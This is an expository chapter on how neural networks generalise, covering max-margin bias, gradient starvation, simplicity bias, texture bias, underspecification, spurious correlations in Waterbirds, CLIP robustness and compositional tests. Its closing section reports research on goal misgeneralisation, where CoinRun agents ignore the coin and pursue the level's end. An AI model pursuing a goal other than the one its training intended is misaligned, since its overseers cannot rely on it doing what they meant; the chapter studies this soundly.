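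Training increases the margin even though the loss contains no term for it, because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score improves. The examples closest to the boundary therefore soon supply nearly all of the remaining gradient.

The theorem requires a linear boundary through the origin that separates the classes, a loss with an exponential tail (such as the logistic loss or cross-entropy), and a fixed, small enough step size. The starting weights don't affect the limit. The distance to the final direction shrinks very slowly, roughly as 1/log *t*, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it. Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. Between 100 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.03 to 0.00003, and the error on held-out images fell from 10.4% to 8.9%. The loss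 on those images doubled meanwhile, because larger weights raised the probability the network gave to its remaining wrong answers.

The choice of optimiser can change how a model classifies a new object. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose the objects have a third measurement, with the training cup at (3, 2, 2) and the other training object at (−3, −2, −2). Plain gradient descent gives a new object at (3, −2, −2) a score proportional to 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, so the model classifies it as a cup. Adam raises all three weights about equally, so the score is proportional to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the model classifies the object as not a cup. In a small experiment, Soudry and colleagues confirmed that Adam does not converge to the maximum-margin direction.

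The proof extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as training a single layer while the rest stays fixed. In an ordinary deep network, the earlier layers change during training, so the network's design and training determine the size of a feature.

### Gradient starvation

The crockery example in centimetres also shows why the weaker feature stays weak. After one step, the cup's score is 10 and its probability is 0.99995. The handle measurement has removed nearly all of the error that would have increased the depth weight, so the next step adds only about 0.0001 to that weight. If depth had been the only measurement, the cup's probability after one step would have been 0.73, and the next step would have added 0.54.

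*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for a case in which common features slow down the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalises it. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i*, roughly how much a small change of the weights along that feature moves the network's outputs on the training set, and let *z*ⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

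d*z*ⱼ* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0

so that making *i* stronger leaves the network responding less to *j*. The paper proves that this happens with cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights, with a penalty on large weights.

In one of the paper's experiments, networks learn to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses shape perfectly can score at most 75%. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, against 73.0% for one trained on grey digits.

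The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. This keeps the outputs small, so some error remains on every example and weaker features keep receiving a gradient. The test score rose to 68.4%. The network had learned shape as well as colour, and was less confident about colour than the ordinary network. It had not unlearned colour, since it did just as badly as the ordinary network (9.4%) on images that showed only colour.

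The result is more convincing as a demonstration than as a remedy, because the experimenters used the test condition to choose their settings. Colour was also the better predictor of the labels in training, so the ordinary network was rewarded for using it. In a further experiment, networks classified celebrity portraits as blond or dark-haired. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. The ordinary network was right on 94.6% of all test images but only 40.4% of those of blond men. With a variant of the output penalty, accuracy was 91.6% overall and 83.2% on blond men.

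Starvation can also help when the strong feature predicts the label equally well in new data, because ignoring the weaker features keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

### Easy features and hard ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a practical way to guess which feature a network will learn when several fit the labels is to check what it represents before training. They drew images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and passed the images through networks with random weights. They then fitted a linear classifier to the inner layers to see which properties it could recover. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture.

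Next they trained networks on images in which two of the properties each predicted the label perfectly. With shape and colour, the trained network represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. With shape and texture, it represented shape better. In both network designs they tried, the order was the same as before training. The less well represented property was sometimes harder to recover from the trained network than from one with random weights, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

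A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on one that predicts the label more accurately. In another experiment, each input was a list of 32 ones and zeros. A single linear layer could extract the feature in the first sixteen, while the feature in the last sixteen was an "exclusive or", which needs several layers. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when that one matched only 80% of the time.

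In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined "easy" precisely for datasets they built themselves. They measured a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as that feature allows. One piece is enough if a single threshold separates cups from other objects, but the boundary needs four if cups and other objects alternate in five bands along a scale.

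In the simplest alternating feature, one class has the value 0 and the other has −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both classes average 0, so putting weight on this feature doesn't help a linear classifier. A network has to combine several units before the feature becomes useful, and by then it may have removed most of the error using a one-threshold feature. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one feature of each kind, relies almost entirely on the one-threshold feature.

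In their experiments, a network trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, used only the simple one. Shuffling the values of all 249 complex features across examples didn't change how the network ranked the test cases, while shuffling the simple feature reduced the ranking to chance. Networks had the capacity to learn the complex features, since they did so with 100% accuracy once the simple one was removed.

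In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs using only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature so that it matched the label only 95% of the time, and left the complex features perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple feature, and scored about 95% on new cases from the same source when 100% was attainable. The shortcut therefore reduced accuracy even though the data hadn't changed, whereas people often describe shortcut features as harmless until the data change. Averaging the predictions of several networks didn't fix this, since each had learned the same feature. These datasets are artificial, with cleanly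 separate features, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold for natural data.

### Shape and texture

The best-known test on natural images sets shape against texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the images into sixteen categories, and the people were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

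When people's responses matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a common fifty-layer image network, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks. All four networks had learned from ImageNet, where a cat's outline and its fur nearly always occur together.

A network can also predict ImageNet labels fairly well with little information about shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, without information about how they fit together. Its five best guesses included the right class for 70% of ImageNet images, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Texture is therefore an effective shortcut feature for ImageNet. The network's design alone does not determine the preference for texture, since the same ResNet-50 classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of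 the time after training on images whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings.

This also explains why networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture, while Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape. Their shapes were large, plain figures from a set of ten, whereas ImageNet's objects, such as dogs and kettles, appear at many angles. Which property is easier to learn depends on both the network and the images, so "networks prefer texture" is too general.

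More recent measurements partly confirm the original finding. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) again found that ResNet-50 chose texture in 70–80% of trials. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), which used a smaller set of images whose shape and texture conflict, standard image networks mostly followed texture, while networks also trained with language followed shape much more often. This fits the evidence that the preference depends on the training signal as well as the network's design.

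What the score measures is less certain. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) spells out the usual formula:

shape bias = *N*(shape) / [*N*(shape) + *N*(texture)]

where each *N* counts the responses that match that cue. Other responses drop out. A network that recognises 10 shapes and 10 textures among 1,280 images scores 50%, and so does one that recognises 600 of each. A high score can therefore mean that a network is poor at textures, without being any good at shapes.

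The test images also have flaws. The 2026 paper shows examples where the "texture" contains recognisable outlines of the object it came from. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues had used pictures of many copies side by side, so a "bottle texture" consisted of bottles. The texture also fills the background in the original images. When *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* removed the texture from the background but kept it on the object, the measured shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as training on painted textures had raised it in others, even though the networks were unchanged. The preference for texture in ordinary ImageNet classifiers still looks real, but the shape-bias percentage is a poor measure of how well a network represents shape.

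### Simplicity as an explanation

Many researchers think neural networks generalise well because they are biased towards simple rules. Mingard and colleagues found that weakening this bias made predictions worse when the target was simple, which is strong evidence that the bias can help. But "simple" has several meanings, and a rule that is simple in one sense may not be simple in another.

Simplicity doesn't explain the dish's label in the example of the handle and the depth, because every candidate boundary is one straight line. The label changed with the unit of measurement because the learner favoured the feature with larger numerical values.

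Parity is among the simplest rules when measured by program length, but among the most complex when measured by polynomial degree. For sixteen inputs, each 1 or −1, the parity rule checks whether the number of −1s is even. A very short program can do this, so the rule's Kolmogorov complexity is low. Written as a polynomial, the rule is the product of all sixteen inputs, which has the highest degree possible, and changing any one input reverses the answer. Hermann and Lampinen's network was slow to learn parity-like rules.

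Researchers have therefore tried to define simplicity in terms closer to what networks do. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because there was no general definition of a feature. They give a definition and a proof for networks with one hidden layer. As *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarises this work, such networks tend to depend on only a few directions in the input. Transformers, the design behind current language models, usually learn the effects of small groups of inputs before those of larger groups. These tendencies are related, but they don't provide a single quantity that can be compared across designs.

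*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures simplicity by frequency, which is low for a rule whose answers change slowly as the input changes. This measure doesn't need the carefully controlled datasets that earlier ones did, and the paper uses it to show that simplicity bias plays different roles in different kinds of image task. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fits a polynomial to the trained network and uses the polynomial's effective degree as the measure. Across several network designs and datasets, this degree tracked generalisation throughout training and predicted it better than sharpness, a common measure of how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

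This correlation could have some other cause. But in the same paper, penalising complexity during training improved generalisation for images, text and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Together with Mingard and colleagues' result, this makes it likely that simplicity, in some suitable sense, contributes to generalisation.

Even a rule's polynomial degree depends on the input encoding. Adding a seventeenth input equal to the parity of the other sixteen would reduce the parity rule's degree from sixteen to one. So the measure is still subject to the problem of grue, even though it can apply to any network.

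The bias also does harm when there is no apparent shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports harm even when every group is equally common in the training data, because some groups are more complex for the model. Shah and colleagues' noisy feature is an even clearer example, since the simpler rule was less accurate in distribution. A bias towards simplicity improves generalisation when the intended concept is simple for the network.

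### Equal test scores and different concepts

In the cases so far, networks have learned the same feature almost every time. On many tasks, however, the labels and the learner's bias allow several outcomes, and the random starting weights help determine which one occurs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

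In an underspecified task, a model that learned the intended concept would score as well as models that learned other features, so the held-out test can't identify it. In other tasks, the training data favour the wrong feature. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks recorded a doctor's judgement, which may have used information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model on those data had to use the marks. Correcting this requires different data.

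D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. They also fine-tuned thirty copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular kind of behaviour. The inputs were distorted ImageNet pictures and pictures from ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table shows the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

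| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the distorted images. Two copies of ResNet-50 classified 51% of ObjectNet images differently, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. Some of this increase is expected, because models that make more mistakes have more ways to differ. The spread in accuracy is better evidence of differences between copies, because on ObjectNet it was larger than chance differences in errors would produce. Some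 copies were therefore consistently better than others.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten versions of a network for diagnosing eye disease, which differed only in how their fine-tuning started. The versions' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. In two of the versions, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

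In maximum-margin theory, a linear classifier approaches the same boundary from every starting point. Deep networks have many solutions of comparable quality, and the starting point can influence which one training reaches. Networks trained from different starting points seem to agree more when the feature they learn is easy, whether or not it is the intended one. When Hermann and Lampinen compared pairs of networks that had learned the same task from different starting points, the representations correlated at 0.62 for shape and 0.41 for texture, which was more difficult to learn.

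D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. To test for a shortcut based on gender, they had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for many other professions. They correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the hundred models, although their scores on the ordinary test all lay between 0.87 and 0.90. Models with a strong gender shortcut were hardly more accurate than those with a weak one, so the models did not need the shortcut to do well on the task.

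Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs that share many words are usually labelled as following, so a model can use shared words as a shortcut. All hundred models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test, but they differed far more on most tests designed so that such shortcuts fail. Some of the difference came from the pretraining seed and remained after fine-tuning on the same labelled sentences. BERT is much smaller than the language models of 2026, and measuring how much their shortcuts vary between seeds would require repeating their pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage of training.

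## How the variety of training data changes what a concept covers

A labelled example can distinguish between two candidate rules only if the rules give different answers for it. Suppose 100 training photographs show waterbirds and landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the kind of bird in 95 of them. Classifying by background and classifying by the bird itself give the same answer for those 95, so only the other five are evidence against the background rule. Adding more photographs with matching backgrounds wouldn't help distinguish the two rules.

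### Five photographs against ninety-five

A small network might have one weight for the bird and one for the background. If each feature has the value 1 or −1 and both weights start at zero, every photograph has an error of 0.5. All 100 photographs push the bird weight in the right direction, for a total push of 50. For the background weight, 95 photographs push one way and five push the other, for a net push of 45. Because these totals are close, the background weight will grow faster than the bird weight if the network encodes backgrounds with slightly larger numbers.

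If the network relies on the background alone, its loss is lowest when it gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer that matches the background. Its average loss is then 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing, and the pushes on the background weight cancel out. The bird weight still gets a push of 9.5, half of it from the five exceptions. With enough training, this tiny network would come to rely on the bird instead, because the maximum-margin boundary for these 100 photographs ignores the background. Without the exceptions, that boundary would use both features equally.

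A large network can also fit the exceptions by recognising those five photographs from incidental details, such as a particular branch, while still using the background to classify the others. It then gets every training label right but classifies new photographs almost exactly as before.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 240 break the pattern, and the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land. A ResNet-50 network fine-tuned in the ordinary way classified every training picture correctly. On test pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

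Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

max over groups *g* of *L*(*g*)

where *L*(*g*) is the average loss within group *g*. In the example of the 100 photographs, the background rule has a loss of 3.0 on the five exceptions, so by this measure it is much worse than guessing.

Changing the objective was not enough. With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on the celebrity portraits, where blond men are rare. A network that has fitted every training picture has almost no loss in any group, so the new objective has almost nothing to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made it harder to fit every picture, either with a large penalty on the weights or by stopping training early. With the large penalty, worst-group training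 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%. With ordinary training and the same penalty, it fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every picture gets the lowest average loss by fitting the large groups and making more errors on the small ones.

The table shows results after a wider search for good settings. Upweighting means drawing examples from every group equally often. The last column is for the task of judging how two sentences are related, where pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictory.

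| Training | Waterbirds, average (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Portraits, worst group (%) | Sentence pairs, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Upweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Worst-group | 93.5 | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Showing the rare groups more often produced most of the gain on pictures, but on sentence pairs it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 3.5 points because the background helps predict the label in that mixture of pictures.

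Both remedies require a group label for each training example. Sagawa and colleagues had these labels because they had added the backgrounds themselves.

### Features that a network has learned but doesn't use

A network can score poorly on the worst group even when it has learned what waterbirds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. On test pictures with ordinary backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4% respectively. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it was about 94% for all three, including the network that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background.

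Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of held-out pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as when the whole network had worst-group training. So the representation already separated the birds well, and the old last layer had weighted the background too heavily.

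These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so some of the ability probably came from there. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, using images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, even a new last layer could not distinguish cars from trucks with high accuracy. When the digit matched 99% of the time, a new last layer could distinguish them almost as well as a network trained on the photographs alone. The 1% of exceptions were enough for the network to learn the harder feature, the type of vehicle, but it relied on that feature only after its last layer was retrained on a balanced set of images.

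Retraining only the last layer doesn't work equally well for every shortcut. Doing so for an ImageNet network on pictures with painted textures raised its share of shape responses from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such pictures gave 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. For Waterbirds, at least, the boundary of the concept depended largely on the final layer's weights, and a small amount of varied data could move it.

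### More sources of images

Nobody can balance a large dataset against every possible shortcut. Collecting images from many sources may weaken some shortcuts without anyone having to list them. If cups appear in cafés, offices, museums and kitchens, no single setting predicts the label well.

CLIP, the image-text model described earlier, made this a practical question because it kept its accuracy on unfamiliar images far better than earlier classifiers had. It differed from them in the number of training images (400 million), the source of those images, the use of captions instead of labels, the contrastive loss, and the use of written prompts to name the classes at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

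They needed a measure that doesn't just reward higher accuracy, since a better classifier usually does better on unfamiliar images too. They fitted a curve *β* that predicts a standard ImageNet model's accuracy on a new test set from its accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that curve:

*ρ* = (accuracy on the new test set) − *β*(accuracy on ImageNet)

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, while CLIP loses about 6. If an ordinary model and CLIP both score 75% on the original test set, the ordinary model scores 63% on ImageNetV2 and CLIP scores 69%. The 6-point gap is CLIP's effective robustness. The other test sets included sketches, paintings and household objects in odd positions.

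To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one set of networks on the photographs with these captions and another on the same photographs with the usual class labels. Both sets of networks lay on roughly the same curve, far below CLIP. Starting from the text half of OpenAI's CLIP model raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

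Fang and colleagues then turned to YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They first trained a network on the photographs alone, by having it match altered copies of the same photograph. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of photographs whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the same collection. Its effective robustness was about the same as CLIP's, although it had no language model and its training used captions only to look up labels.

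Contrastive training on ImageNet alone and changes to the prompts each produced little or no robustness. The size of the training set did not explain the robustness either, since earlier work had found that removing a random part of a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. This fits the bird example, where ten times as many photographs from the same source would still contain five exceptions in every hundred.

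Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust mainly because its training images are more diverse, and that captions help indirectly by making such images easy to collect. They have good evidence that captions are not a direct cause, at least for the fairly weak models they could train. Their evidence for diversity is less direct, because the experiments replaced one source of images with another, and the sources differ in more than diversity. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

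### How often a concept appears

A varied collection can still contain very few examples of a particular concept. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five image-text collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. A picture counted only if its caption named the concept and a separate image-tagging network also detected it. The table gives accuracy for networks of one design, grouped by how often the concept appeared in pretraining.

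| Pretraining collection | 0 times (%) | 1–10 (%) | 10–100 (%) | 100–1,000 (%) | 1,000–10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

From the second column on, each tenfold increase in the number of examples raises accuracy by a roughly similar amount, averaging 10.5 points for CC-12M. At that rate, a gain of about 20 points takes a hundred times as many examples. Researchers call classification "zero-shot" when a model gets no labelled examples for the task. Udandarao and colleagues argue that the term is misleading here, because the models do well mainly on concepts that were common in their pretraining data.

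Models might also be more accurate on common concepts because those concepts are easier to recognise, or because the training collections contain near-copies of the test images. To check for the effect of near-copies, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on a collection of 200 million images from which the 50 million most similar to the test sets had been removed. Accuracy fell, but the trend remained. It also appeared in a model trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. Neither check varied the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else fixed, so differences in intrinsic difficulty might still contribute to the trend.

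The table also shows that a concept's own frequency only partly explains the results. Concepts with one to ten examples reached 12.0% in the smallest collection and 52.1% in the largest. The groups contain different concepts, so the comparison is rough, but a gap this large suggests that a network can learn a rare concept partly from examples of other concepts. In LAION-400M, concepts with a count of zero did about as well as those with a few examples. The count misses some examples, however, so the network may have seen these concepts in training.

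A new crawl of the web mostly adds examples of concepts that were already common, which limits how much larger collections help with rare ones. More than two thirds of the concepts had negligible frequencies relative to the size of the collections, and the frequencies in different collections were strongly correlated (between 0.63 and 0.97). Udandarao and colleagues therefore collected about 130,000 test images of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet but 45.3% on these images. The gap was smaller for larger models, falling from 25 percentage points for the smallest network pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs, to 17 for the largest.

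Accuracy dipped for the most frequent concepts in two of the collections. Udandarao and colleagues suspect that the words for these concepts are often ambiguous, like "watch", or very broad, like "dog". "Cup" is also on their list of very frequent concepts. A thousand more pictures captioned "cup" may include both trophies and teacups, so they won't necessarily make the boundary of either sense clearer.

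### New combinations of known parts

Some cases are new only in how they combine familiar parts. For example, a network may have seen blue bowls and red cups but no blue cups. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't recombine parts systematically, and so can't be good models of the mind.

SCAN is a test in which a network must translate short commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one version, the training data show "jump" only on its own, while "walk" and other verbs appear in many combinations. The test then uses commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) report that an ordinary network made no errors on new commands of the familiar kind but got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong. The training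 data were equally consistent with "jump" behaving like other verbs and with "jump" being an exception that occurs alone, and nothing in ordinary training favoured the first rule.

Lake and Baroni kept a standard network design but divided its training into many small tasks, or episodes. In each episode, the network receives some worked examples and a new command, and its weights change according to how well it answers. For SCAN, they shuffled the meanings of words between episodes. This penalises storing one fixed meaning for "jump" and rewards reading the meaning from the worked examples and combining it with the other words. The weights stay fixed after training. The error rate on the "jump" commands fell from 99.27% to 0.22%.

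Another experiment compared the method with people, using invented words and coloured circles. In one version, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Wif blicket dax" is green, red, green, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. Someone who has learned the separate words can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green, because "kiki" puts the blue first. Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and then answered ten new commands, and 80.7% of their answers were correct. A network trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules, was right 82.4% of the time.

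The network also made errors like those people made, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such errors in the training answers, at about the rate they had observed in people, so the network's errors are weaker evidence of a human-like bias than they would otherwise be.

The accuracy on new combinations is more impressive, and a later study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, found something similar with colours and animals. After training on many related tasks, a network could handle combinations of the two that were missing from its examples. Like people, it did better when related examples came together in blocks than when they were mixed.

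But training on shuffled words didn't help with every kind of novelty. The error rate was 100% on SCAN commands that require longer outputs than any in training, and on three new kinds of sentence structure in a second test. With the coloured circles, where the training tasks were different, the network did cope with longer outputs than its worked examples contained (77.8% correct, compared with 72.5% for people). Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the tasks on which the network practised, even if the items in it are new. Practice therefore widened the range of tasks that count as in distribution, but it didn't give the network a general ability to recombine parts.

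### Boards with more objects

*AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) tests other kinds of novelty in a game. Its agents (networks that choose actions) must clear a 6 × 6 board by moving each object into one of four buckets. Each object has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. For example, each colour may have its own bucket, or objects may have to leave the board in reading order. The agent learns only from whether the game accepts a move. Nine objects can be arranged in about 6 × 10¹⁸ ways, and an agent played at most 10,000 games per run, so almost every board was new even in distribution.

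Some agents received the board as a grid that records which colours and shapes occupy each square. During training, objects appeared only on alternate squares, like the white squares of a chessboard. When Mathew and colleagues allowed objects on the other squares too, error rates rose from 25–35% to 55–75% for most rules, and to above 80% for several that depend on position. These agents had learned much of each rule separately for each square.

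Other agents received a list of objects, each with its colour, shape and position. They trained on boards with nine objects and then played on boards with sixteen. Errors rose only modestly for rules that link a colour or shape to a bucket, but often much more for rules about order. This makes sense because an agent has to compare all the objects to find the next one in reading order, while the correct bucket for a red object doesn't depend on how many others there are. The two kinds of agent faced different tests, so the results don't show which input format generalises better overall.

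Mathew and colleagues also tested combinations of rules, including one that joined reading order with a requirement to use the nearest bucket. Agents with the object list learned this combination about five times as fast if they had already learned the two parts separately, while agents with the grid gained little. Practising some unrelated rules first also sped up learning for the agents with the list, and practising others slowed it, so the gain from earlier practice doesn't come only from reusing the right parts. Most of these results rest on a small number of training runs.

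### The edge of the tested region

Ruling out every shortcut for "waterbird" by balancing the data would require pictures of every combination of label and properties. With one yes/no property, such as the background, there are four combinations. With ten properties there are 2¹¹ = 2,048. If each combination had 56 pictures, as the smallest group in Waterbirds does, the dataset would need 114,688 pictures, which is feasible. With twenty properties it would need about 117 million, and each further property would double the number.

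Networks can often generalise correctly without seeing every combination, as the systematic use of "jump" shows, but this depends partly on their inductive bias. Balancing a dataset covers only the properties that somebody has thought of. If one camera took all the waterbird pictures and none of the others, a network could still learn the rule "taken with that camera", even if the backgrounds were perfectly balanced.

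More varied data rules out particular alternatives to the intended concept and so widens the range of cases that training covers. Boards with twenty-five objects would still be new to agents trained on boards with sixteen. Training in that game could include every possible number of objects, because the board holds only 36. But commands, sentences and sums have no maximum length, so any finite training set leaves out longer ones.

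## How reward and human ratings generalise

The agents in the game of hidden rules learned from a simple form of reward, a number that scores what a network did. A reward scores only the answer that the network tried, whereas a label gives the right answer for the input. A reward alone doesn't show whether another answer would have scored higher, or which property of the situation determined the score.

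### Learning from a score

Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that a network chooses action *a* in situation *s*, *R* the reward that follows, and *J* the average reward. Policy-gradient methods change the weights in the direction

∇*J* = E[*R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

The network tries an action, and the training step makes that action more probable in proportion to the reward. When a task takes many actions, *R* is the total reward and the formula adds up the terms for all the actions.

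Suppose a robot arm must pick a red cup or a blue bowl from a tray, and picking the cup earns a reward of 1. The network has one weight each for "red", "blue", "cup" and "bowl", adds up the weights that apply to each object, and turns the two scores into probabilities with softmax. With all weights at zero, each object has a probability of 0.5. If the arm picks the bowl, the reward is zero and the weights don't change. If it picks the cup, a training step of size 1 raises "red" and "cup" to 0.5 and lowers "blue" and "bowl" to −0.5. A blue cup and a red bowl would then both score zero, so the network would be equally likely to pick either. If it encoded colours with slightly larger numbers than shapes, it would be more likely to pick the red bowl.

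The label "cup" would have produced the same step as the successful attempt. So with rewards of 1 and 0, this formula trains the network to imitate its own successful attempts. The network learns nothing about actions it never tries, because all its examples come from its own attempts.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This was the first clear demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other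 than what it was meant to learn from its reward.

To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues use an agent's path to estimate how likely it is that the agent is heading for some goal rather than following a fixed habit. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

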